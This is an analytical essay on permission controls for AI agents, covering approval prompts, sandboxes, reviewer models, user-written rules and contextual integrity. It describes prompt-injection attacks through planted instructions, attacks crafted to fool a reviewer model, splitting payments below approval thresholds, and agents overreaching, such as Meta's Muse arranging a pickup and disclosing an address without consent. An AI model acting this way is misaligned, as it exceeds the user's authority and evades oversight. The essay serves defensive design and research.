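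Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median speeds, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence-based prompt. At the best prompt's error rates, a user who faced ten harmful requests among 1,000 would still approve two or three of them and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Real results could well be worse. Hossain and colleagues note that habituation becomes the main danger when harmful requests are rare, but half the requests in their study were harmful, so their volunteers had no chance to grow used to harmless ones. A good prompt can roughly halve the errors of someone who reads it, which is a large gain for a few important decisions, but it does not make it practical to supervise hundreds of small ones.

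The researchers then let software act on the same evidence without asking for approval. It traced where each file came from and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it could not check. For one test agent, the number of runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed harmless runs fell only from 104 to 100. Without access to the user's restriction, the software caught only 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, instead of 69. So software can take over much of the checking, but in this design the user still has to say what she does not want.

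### What designers use in place of prompts

If attention is limited, asking less often may be safer, but only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that safety is highest when the agent asks about only some actions, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found a small effect of this kind in a simulation. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the agent asked about every action, 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and 62% when it never asked. The rate at which the simulated users tired was assumed, and different assumptions changed the ranking.

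A sandbox is the simplest way to ask users for fewer approvals. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. With the sandbox on, the agent can also write inside the project folder without asking, and by default it cannot reach the network. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The user no longer has to judge most commands, because the sandbox limits the damage a bad one can do.

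Zhong and colleagues traced 41 of their 290 reports partly to sandboxes that did not suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agent then offered to rerun the command outside the sandbox. After enough of these offers, users tended to switch the sandbox off. Files inside a sandbox also remained exposed to the agent's mistakes.

Another option is to let the user judge the results. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent detected and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. This suits the way many people already work, since 52.3% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues check the output once the agent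 has finished. But it works only for actions that software can reverse. Nobody can take back a customer list after a stranger has received it, so the file system still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

#### Automatic review

Automatic review, as in Claude Code's auto mode, uses a second model to review actions instead of the user. Auto mode allows low-risk actions such as reading files, along with edits inside the project folder, and sends the rest to the reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives what the user typed and the tool calls the agent wants to make. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or tool output, which might contain a planted instruction. The reviewer starts with a fast check that errs towards blocking, and if that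 check flags an action, it reasons through the case before deciding.

How well a reviewer can spot harmful requests depends heavily on where the reviewer's information comes from. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models judge the same requests in two forms. When the models read the agent's own description, they refused 30% of the harmful requests. When they read a summary that separate software had built from the actual tool call, they refused 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when reading the summary, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text that looked suspicious. The study involved no human approvers, but a person who reads only the agent's description lacks the same facts that the models lacked.

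In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its reviewer model blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

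In the latest results, from August, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 937 of 1,053. It also missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to fool it, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. Neither figure shows whether the reviewer has become better at catching real overreach, 17% of which it missed in March. Miss rates also vary widely between tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which the miss rate was 81%.

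The August experiment also allows a rough estimate of what a person adds to automatic review. The testers refused only 6 commands that the model would have allowed, while the model blocked 800 that the testers approved. If either could block a command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% with the model alone to 89.6%, a very small gain for the effort of answering every prompt. This estimate applies to commands that are plainly dangerous. A person would probably add more where the danger depends on what she meant, which is where the model made most of its mistakes in March.

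Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. A model also graded the harm.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode in recent versions. Users can switch to manual approval, and administrators can choose the default for their organisation. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic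 still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This shifts much of the responsibility from the user to the designer. The designer used to let the user decide whether to approve each action, and now makes that decision with a reviewer model that the designer selected and instructed. The user is responsible for saying clearly what she wants, since the reviewer can judge that only from her words.

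### Why developers and office workers get different controls

Anthropic began with the view that a user's ability to judge an approval prompt depends on their expertise, according to its May account of how it contains its agents. The typical Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and knows which of them delete files, so Anthropic thought it reasonable to ask for approval. An office worker who uses Claude Cowork cannot be expected to notice that a line of symbols and abbreviations would delete every temporary file in a folder.

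For Cowork, Anthropic therefore runs the commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. Code there can reach the folder the user has connected but not the rest of her files, and her passwords stay outside the virtual machine. She does not have to approve commands she cannot understand. She still chooses the folder, a decision she can make because it concerns her own files. Anthropic wants administrators to set the boundary in cases like this, because a user who was prompted would be approving something she could not judge.

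This reasoning is sound for office workers, but the August experiment casts doubt on the other half of it. People hired for a coding study missed most of the plainly dangerous commands, so being able to read a command is not enough if users don't stop to read it. Anthropic had already noticed that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works, because they watch for signs of trouble instead of checking each step. Anthropic warns that watching for trouble also becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

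The case for fixed boundaries therefore applies to developers too, at least for actions that would do serious damage. It supports taking only technical questions away from users. The office worker cannot judge a shell command, but she may know better than any administrator whether a customer should receive a particular file. Fixed boundaries can also fail, and Anthropic has had to repair several of its own.

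### Harm that no single prompt shows

Even a careful, expert and unhurried user would miss some attacks, because the harm comes from many actions added together. Suppose the office worker's company lets her agent pay bills of up to $100 without asking. A planted instruction could make the agent send ten payments of $90 without triggering an approval request. If the company lowered the limit so that she had to approve each payment, she would see ten ordinary-looking bills, and no request would show the $900 total.

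Kodathala and colleagues simulated this kind of attack in October 2026. An attacker-controlled agent split a large payment into pieces that were each below the approval threshold. The attack always succeeded when the software only checked payments one by one, and never succeeded when it also kept a running total. Under the standard settings, the software required new approval once a user's agent had taken more than five actions or spent more than $200 within ten minutes, regardless of any earlier permission. In the example, the third payment would bring the total to $270, so the agent would have to ask for approval.

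No people took part in the simulation, and the result follows almost directly from whether the software adds up the payments. Adding them up is still easy to get wrong in practice. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user authorise an agent to spend within a budget. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference version applies the budget to total spending only if the company that builds the protocol into its product stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments can each be approved even if together they exceed the budget.

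The company would also need a cap on daily or monthly spending, because an agent that paid out $180 every ten minutes would never cross the $200 limit but could spend nearly $26,000 in a day. An administrator can set such a cap for the company account. The worker could set one for her household bills if her agent offered the option and she could judge in advance how much was too much.

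## Whether users can set good rules in advance

Users who tire of judging each action might do better to set rules once, before the agent starts. The office worker could write "never send customer data outside the company" and "ask me before paying anyone new", and software would apply both rules from then on. She would see fewer prompts, and deadline pressure could not weaken rules she had already set. Much of the research that Michael and Roesner surveyed aims to let users set such rules. In the layered scheme, the rules would give users their own layer beneath the limits set by designers and administrators.

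Setting rules in advance works only if users write rules that determine what an agent may do, and software can recognise the actions those rules cover. Both have proved harder than they sound.

### An experiment with user-written rules

Ting Yan tested the idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment run in August 2026. The analysis covers 113 US adults, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing some trip plans. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were needed to do what the participant had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, or reading private messages.

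One group approved or refused every action. A second group had automatic review, which let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. People in the third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

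| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). They felt about as much in control as the others.

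The main reason is that participants mostly put off the decision. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which leaves the decision to a later prompt, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Under these rules, participants were asked about 199 overreaching actions and approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreaching actions ran because of an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, along with 11 required ones.

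It is less clear why the rule-writers approved so much more than the other groups. Selection explains part of it. Anyone who chose "never" for private data got no prompts about it, so only the more permissive people answered those prompts. But 31 of the 35 rule-writers got a prompt about an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy, and 19 bought it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought it, against 35% of those asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who have set rules assume that any action they are asked about has already passed some check. Yan did not collect their reasons, so this is a guess.

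The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants risked no money or data of their own. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and some of those judgements are a matter of taste. All 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and many real travellers would welcome it.

Yan also assigned people to groups at random only at first, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. This probably did not create the result, because the gaps were larger in the initial random sample (25.0 and 19.0 points), although that sample had only 16 rule-writers. The evidence is weaker for the comparison with automatic review, which was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for making several comparisons at once. The comparison with approving every action remained significant.

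### Why people chose "ask"

"Ask" was often a sensible rule because the categories were broad, and it is right not to ban or permit everything in a category that mixes wanted and unwanted actions. The spending rule, for example, had to cover both the ride the user wanted and the lounge pass she didn't. Before the task, participants had judged two examples in each category. In 66 cases, a rule-writer gave different answers to the two examples, and in 53 of those the rule-writer chose "ask" for the category.

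This doesn't explain the choices about private data, where both examples described an agent opening accounts or messages that the user had not asked it to touch. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Nothing they needed that day required private data, so "never" would not have blocked anything useful. They could not have known this in advance, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But those who chose it then approved 32 of the 46 attempts to read their bank transactions or private messages, when they could have refused them.

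Participants also did not always stick to their earlier answers. Of the overreaching actions they were prompted to approve, 56 matched an example they had previously answered with "never", and they approved 24 of these. They may have had good reasons to change their minds in those cases, or they may have clicked without thinking. Either way, asking people what they want is not enough to get a rule that binds the agent. Yan suggests that before users choose "ask", a product should show them which actions they would be prompted about and how often.

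### What central rules would have done on the same day

Yan's experiment had no group whose rules came from an administrator, so it cannot show whether administrators would have done better. The table below shows what fixed central rules would have blocked on the scripted day, calculated from the published list of actions rather than measured in the experiment.

| Central rule | Overreach stopped (of 7) | Required actions lost (of 11) |
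|---|---|---|
| "Never" for all four categories | 7 | 6 |
| "Never" for spending and private data | 4 | 1 |
| "Never" for private data only | 2 | 0 |
| Block everything the reviewing model referred to the user | 7 | 3 |

The total ban would have been useless in practice. It would have stopped all the overreach, but the traveller would have had no ride to the airport, the dinner host would have received no reply and the roommate would have heard nothing.

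A ban covering only private data looks much better, though by itself it stops only 29% of the overreach, less than user-written rules did. It is more useful when added to users' own decisions. If the ban had applied to all three groups and they had answered everything else as they did, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 59.6% to 69.7% with approval of every action, from 53.9% to 65.9% with automatic review, and from 39.6% to 54.3% with user-written rules. This substantial gain from one locked rule supports the layered position more than it supports either extreme.

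However, locking private data blocked none of the required actions partly because Yan happened to place one of them, searching the user's inbox for trip confirmations, outside the private-data category. An administrator who locked "private information" in a real product might well have blocked that search too, and much of the trip planning with it.

Spending shows the limits of coarse rules most clearly. The unwanted purchases cost $12 and $25, and the wanted ride cost $35, so any spending cap low enough to stop either unwanted purchase would also stop the ride. The only relevant difference is that the user had asked for the ride.

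The reviewing model did better than any category rule, probably because it had the user's request. It flagged all seven overreaching actions as doubtful, and only three required ones. If the designer had told it to block these actions instead of referring them to the user, it would have stopped as much overreach as the total ban and blocked half as many required actions. The experiment tested one model on 18 scripted actions with no attacker, so the numbers mean little outside it. But they suggest that knowing the task matters more than who writes the rule. A central ban works well when the action is unacceptable whatever the user is doing. When the same kind of action is sometimes wanted and sometimes not, an administrator's broad rule has the same defect as a user's.

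### Narrow rules made from single requests

People might commit more readily to narrower rules. For example, if the worker has approved several messages to the same supplier, the agent could offer a rule that allows messages to that supplier, and still ask about messages to anyone else. Li, Khabra and colleagues built an enforcement point, ConLeash, that creates rules of this kind (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026).

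ConLeash describes a call by four properties: where the data comes from (*s*), where it goes (*d*), whether it is sensitive (*t*), and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting (*E*). A new call *c* is covered by an earlier grant *g* only if it is no wider in any of the four:

*c* ≤ *g* exactly when *s*(*c*) ≤ *s*(*g*), *d*(*c*) ≤ *d*(*g*), *t*(*c*) ≤ *t*(*g*) and *E*(*c*) ⊆ *E*(*g*)

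Suppose the worker's agent wants to send an invoice to her accountant. An ordinary "always allow" button would let it send any file to anyone from then on. ConLeash could instead offer to always allow the agent to send files from the invoice folder to that accountant. If the agent later tried to send the customer list to a stranger, the permission would cover neither the folder nor the recipient, so ConLeash would ask again.

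The worker can also write a prohibition in ordinary language, such as "never send customer files to outsiders". A language model translates it into a formal rule, and ConLeash then blocks matching calls without asking her, even if she has otherwise allowed them. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as the agent handles it, so the agent cannot evade the prohibition by compressing a file before sending it.

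Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of 1,435 tool calls, they marked 291 as going beyond what the user had allowed earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of these (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and an ordinary "always allow" for each tool caught none. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers marked the calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of these calls may have been harmless. But in one case that mattered, an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

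Absolute prohibitions were less reliable. The researchers also ran ConLeash on 984 artificial sequences of tool calls, and it judged 98.2% of the individual steps correctly. But of the sequences that broke a prohibition, it handled every step correctly in only 86.4% when the agent used one tool server, and in 73.9% when it used several. Some failures arose because its rule language cannot, for instance, distinguish a company's own addresses from outside ones on a calendar invitation or limit a permission to today.

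Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and a conventional set of buttons, and 15 preferred ConLeash. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional buttons. An earlier grant covered 41.9% of tool calls, so these ran without a prompt. Each person also wrote three prohibitions for a live agent. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48, and the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to translate.

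These results fit the idea that people avoid broad commitments but will make narrow ones, especially when considering a concrete case. But the evidence is thin. Most of the 16 participants already used AI agents at least weekly, and the researchers recruited them through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. The figures also measure how people grant access, not how well they refuse it. When an agent crosses a boundary, ConLeash still has to prompt the user, and Yan's rule-writers approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. A prohibition avoids that weakness because it leaves nothing to approve. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners set firmer limits on sensitive data, destructive actions and privileged access than on routine work, so these may be the best areas to offer users a "never" rule.

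### Predicting what the user would choose

Software could also work out a user's preferences from a short description of her attitudes, without asking her to write any rules. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied this approach for phone apps, which pose a similar problem to agents. They had 307 people write a few sentences about how they felt about sharing data, then collected 14,682 of their decisions on whether apps could use things like their location, camera or contacts.

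A language model given no information about the person matched 66.5% of these decisions. Given the person's own statement, which took about eight minutes to write, it matched 70.4%, a small gain. The effect varied widely between people, with agreement rising by 55 percentage points for one and falling by 33 for another. Some of the people whose statements reduced agreement most had expressed a strong view and then done the opposite.

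The low agreement may partly reflect choices that users would regret. Groschupp and colleagues showed people the model's decision and reasoning in cases where they and the model disagreed over whether to allow access. People then sided with the model in 49% of cases. They did so more often when they had allowed access and the model refused it (60%) than when they had refused and the model allowed it (27%). The study cannot establish whether the model caught mistakes or was just persuasive.

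People also approved too many requests, refusing only 55% of those for something the app plainly did not need. A model that faithfully copies its user's decisions will approve too many as well.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, predicted people's data-sharing choices from their earlier ones. They asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant and decide which data it could share with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. The predictor combined a language model with a second method. The language model was given the user's past choices and details such as age and trust in AI. The second method, similar to the one online shops use for recommendations, was based on the idea that people who have made the same choices as each other so far will probably do so again.

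The combined predictor was right 85.1% of the time. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that users wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of what they were willing to share. The accuracy is less impressive given that a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, the proportion of test cases in which users had chosen to share. For a user with no history, the predictor was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. With the user's choices on one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

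Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the software decided only the cases it was most confident about, but these were about a quarter of the total, and the user would have to decide the rest. It also did worst on some of the most sensitive data, including payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused when the user would have agreed. Wrongly refusing is safer than wrongly agreeing, but it prevents the agent from using the worker's card to pay her bills.

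The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues kept only the answers "always share" and "never share" and dropped those where the user wanted to be asked next time. In Yan's experiment, 81% of the rules were of that last kind. Yan's rule-writers also approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them, and a perfect predictor of their decisions would have done the same. Predictions can spare people routine questions about low-risk data, such as their taste in music, but they cannot supply judgment that the user did not exercise.

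### Matching rules to actions

In the experiment, Yan assigned each of the 18 actions to a category by hand. A real product has to do this automatically, for tools its designer may never have seen.

Yan separately built software in which a language model reads a tool's name, description and input format, and labels what the tool can do. For comparison, three people had independently labelled 120 tools. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong, and raised needless interruptions to 7%. The model gave five of ten deliberately difficult tools different action labels from one run to the next.

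The software also evaluates the tool, not how the agent uses it, so it cannot distinguish harmless uses of a versatile tool from harmful ones. Yan tested only honest descriptions, but the maker of a malicious tool could describe it as harmless. Yan concludes that the software is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

Checking each action instead of each tool avoids some of these errors. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that read a proposed action and a list of rules and return a probability that each rule applies. The test used 2,643 artificial actions by coding agents. When each rule had a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models detected 85–90% of the hazards but also interrupted 12–32% of the harmless actions. Each rule rarely caused a false alarm, but the software checked every action against 23 rules, so the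 false alarms added up.

Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover reduced both missed hazards and interruptions of harmless actions. One model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of hazards with the examples, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On scenarios written later, interruptions fell from 25.0% to 6.7%. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of control, and the test did not include determined attackers. Still, nearly all the models tested improved. For the strongest models, the improvement remained when the examples no longer named specific commands, which suggests that these models could already interpret the commands and that the examples helped mainly by showing where the rule ended.

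Yan counted moving an e-mail to the trash as deletion, whereas Beno's dataset includes it as a harmless action that only resembles deletion. A user who wrote "never delete anything" could therefore get different protection from two products, even if both worked correctly.

Translating a written rule into formal logic makes enforcement consistent, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the rule's wording. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends checking that every requirement has a matching formal rule, and looking for contradictions and unexpected permissions before the policy takes effect.

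*AC4A* (2026) gives part of this work to the user. She can type that the agent may see her calendar for July, then review the formal permission that a language model produces. She also has to keep track of overlapping permissions, because if she removes one, the agent can still read the shared entries under the other. Programmers might manage this, but the people in Yan's experiment were not programmers.

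In Beno's test, two language models wrote the examples that made the rules work, and one of their sources was a detailed rulebook. Few users would write such a rulebook themselves. If a designer offers plain-language rules, the designer will largely have decided what counts as deleting, even if the user chooses the rule "never delete".

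## What users know that administrators do not

Users approve too many requests and write vague rules, but that is a reason to let someone else decide only if someone else would do better. The strongest argument for user authority is that nobody else has the necessary knowledge:

1. Whether an agent's action is right depends on the user's purpose and situation.
2. Only the user knows these fully.
3. They change while the agent works.
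4. So a rule that somebody else fixed in advance will often be wrong.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's agent Muse manage the listing. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse struck a deal with a buyer without Robb's knowledge and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. A ban on giving out addresses would not have suited the job, because a buyer who is collecting something needs one. This message was wrong because Robb was not at home and had not agreed to the pickup, which he knew but an administrator would not.

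The case supports the claim about knowledge better than it supports the conclusion. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* (2026), Robb told Muse afterwards, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." Meta could have shipped that rule as a default, because its designers did not need to know where Robb was that evening to know that Muse should ask him.

There is good evidence that people's wishes depend on the situation. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses Wu and colleagues' data on sharing choices, reports that people would share their location with one app but not another, and that few requests got the same answer from everyone. Wu and colleagues found differences even within a single area of life such as travel, where participants accepted that some tasks require sensitive documents but did not want an agent to fetch and share them automatically.

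The claim that only the user knows enough is too strong. The office worker knows why she wants to send the customer list, but her administrator may know that a contract with one customer forbids it. Changing circumstances are also a problem for users' own standing rules. If she lets her agent write freely to a supplier in March and the company falls out with that supplier in June, her rule is as outdated as an administrator's would be. Michael and Roesner make this criticism of two proposed systems, which turn a user's answer to one request into a policy for later ones and give her no way to prevent or reverse it. Changing circumstances are a reason to decide each case as it comes up, but users are least attentive when they decide this way.

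How often a central rule will be wrong depends on how much people disagree. Suppose a share *q* of users want an action allowed and the rest want it blocked. The best single rule is wrong for the smaller group. If users choose for themselves, and a share *e* of them choose wrongly by their own standards, then leaving the choice to them produces fewer mistakes when

*e* < min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

If users are evenly split over whether an agent should send passport details to small travel agencies, any single rule is wrong for half of them, so letting users choose works better even if four in ten choose wrongly. If only one user in a thousand wants an agent to upload passwords to an unknown site, letting users choose works better than a ban only if fewer than one in a thousand choose wrongly. These comparisons assume that wrongly allowing an action does as much harm as wrongly blocking it. When wrongly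 allowing it does more harm, as with passwords, the case for a ban is stronger.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of its setting. Older accounts treat privacy as secrecy or control, so that information is either public or private. Her theory explains why one transfer of information can be acceptable when a nearly identical one is not. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an employee whose privacy is violated when her medical history reaches her co-workers. Her doctors can share the same history with one another without violating her privacy.

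*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it is sent, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. A description that omits any of these is ambiguous. The table applies the parameters to two messages that the office worker's agent might send.

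| Parameter | List sent to the auditor | List sent to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's customers | The company's customers |
| Sender | The company, through the worker's agent | The company, through the worker's agent |
| Type of information | Names and contact details | Names and contact details |
| Recipient | An auditor the company has hired | Unknown |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for an audit | None; a planted instruction asked for it |

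The mail software processes these as two messages with the same attachment and different email addresses. In Robb's case even the recipient was ordinary, since buyers do receive sellers' addresses. Sharing the address violated the transmission principle because the seller had not agreed to the pickup.

Michael and Roesner's passport rule, which allows passport details to be sent only to recognised airlines, doesn't account for the setting either. It blocks an appropriate message to one traveller's specialist agency, which needs the details just as an airline would, and it still allows airlines to receive the details of a traveller who never wants them shared.

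These travellers need different remedies. The one who wants no sharing can add her own prohibition, which the layered scheme always permits. The agency's customer needs the rule loosened, which she can do only if the designer made it a default that users can change. Alternatively, the designer could write a better rule that allows sharing with whichever business is making the booking the user asked for. The agency's customer would then not need to change any settings, but the software would have to tell a real agency from a fake site that collects passports. A fixed list of airlines is crude, but it doesn't require the software to make that judgment.

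Michael and Roesner cite work on contextual integrity in arguing for user-level rules, but that theory relies on social norms rather than each user's decision. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control personal information, and in her later account consent is only one of many "transmission principles", or conditions for sharing information. She accepts, for example, that health officials may sometimes receive a patient's information against the patient's wishes, to contain a disease. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she criticises notifying people and asking for consent, because this assumes that they can understand every fact relevant to their choice. She prefers substantive norms for each setting that limit what anyone may collect and share.

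An administrator may know such norms better than a user does. Nissenbaum notes that rules for access to hospital records are manageable because a hospital has a limited range of roles and types of information. Rules for a general-purpose agent are much harder to write. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one instruction may lead an agent to act across several services and settings at once, so the relevant norms are hard to identify in advance. Researchers disagree about whether to revise the theory for agents, supplement it or replace it. But for the passport and the keyboard, the theory fairly clearly implies that the rule has to fit the setting and that the user is often the best source of information about the setting, though it does not follow that she should have the final word.

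### Whether software can replace people's judgment

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian give five reasons why agents' security will continue to need people. They compare people with models, not users with administrators, and most of the written policies they found in products come from developers or administrators. So the five reasons, even if they all hold, don't settle which people should decide.

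Users' requests can be imprecise. An automatic reviewer judges an agent's actions against what the user asked for, but "fix this bug" does not specify which files the agent may change. A user who types "read the file and follow its instructions" has authorised whatever an attacker put in the file. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went too far, and in one of them an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code project. Imprecise wording also undermines the rules users write.

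Some requests leave out information that even a more capable model cannot recover. Wang, Li and Tian cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which programming agents that could ask questions succeeded at up to 74% more tasks than those that could not. Those experiments measured success at programming, not safety. Still, missing information is the strongest of the five reasons, because it applies however capable the model is. An agent sometimes needs an answer from the user, which is different from needing her permission. The office worker can say which Chris she meant without having the power to remove the lock on the customer folder.

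Wang, Li and Tian also argue that a model guarding another model can be compromised by the same attack, however capable models become. But that risk depends on what the guarding model reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes. The reviewer receives a description of the action but none of the web page's text, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly, though the page may still influence what the agent proposes. Wang, Li and Tian reply that restricted reviewers suit only narrow decisions, because specially trained judges lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Chrome's reviewer does make only narrow decisions, approving or vetoing one action at a time.

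The paper's fourth reason is that stating an intention directly is more reliable than having a model infer it. Software can check "read only files in the project folder" exactly, whereas a model deciding whether a system file is relevant to repairing a website has to guess at things the user never said. This is true of exact rules, but most end users write in ordinary language, which a model must then interpret. One rule-writing tool that the paper cites produced only 71% of the rules it should have. Exact rules are also just as reliable when an administrator writes them.

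### What wide use proves

The remaining reason is industry practice. Approval prompts, scope settings and written policies are each common among the 21 products in the survey, and Wang, Li and Tian call this a natural experiment that validates human participation. But they did not compare how often harm occurred with and without these controls, as an experiment would. They also describe current human participation as "broken", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its popularity shows it works.

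Ease of building explains the popularity of approval prompts at least as well. A designer can add one with a dialog box and a few lines of code. It needs no reviewing model or labelled examples of dangerous actions, because the user does the work of answering. Companies would probably ship such a control whether or not it worked well. The paper's closest thing to outcome data is that every public incident in its sample involved a product that allowed actions unless the user locked them down. Designers choose that default, but nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how many people used each product.

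Practice has also begun to shift toward automatic review, though wide use is not proof. The survey's tables omit Chrome, although Parker described its reviewer in December 2025, before the survey's cut-off. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a business service that, by default, compares each tool call with the user's request. *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass Amherst, traces the design to *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), in which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian argued that security must adapt to contexts nobody can encode by hand. Anthropic made automatic review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026.

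Adoption of automatic review is slightly better evidence, since running a second model costs the designer money, but fewer interruptions also make a product easier to sell. Parker gives no figures for how often Chrome's reviewer is right. Chrome still asks the user before it signs in with a saved password or opens a banking site, and tries to ask before it completes a purchase or sends a message.

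Wang, Li and Tian answer the objection that people cannot keep up with agents by pointing to browser security warnings, which most users ignored until researchers redesigned them. They say part of the improvement came from making safe defaults automatic. Since designers set those defaults, the example suggests that users make better decisions when designers leave them fewer to make.

### Risks to oneself and risks to others

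A user might deserve the final say even when she knows less than the designer. Adults may lend money to unreliable friends, and on this view they may also let an agent take risks with their own data and money. John Stuart Mill made the classic case in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may override an adult's choice to prevent harm to others, but not merely for her own good.

The limits that a designer sets on an agent may also serve the designer's own interests. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks whether companies design assistants for users or to exploit them, and warns that the data these products collect may attract exploitation. All but one of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed assume that the agent's provider is benign, so they offer little to a user who wants to keep her data off the provider's servers. This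 is evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that any particular rule was written against users. A user often cannot tell whose interests a rule serves. If a shopping agent buys only from "approved" shops, for example, the designer may be preventing fraud or favouring its partners.

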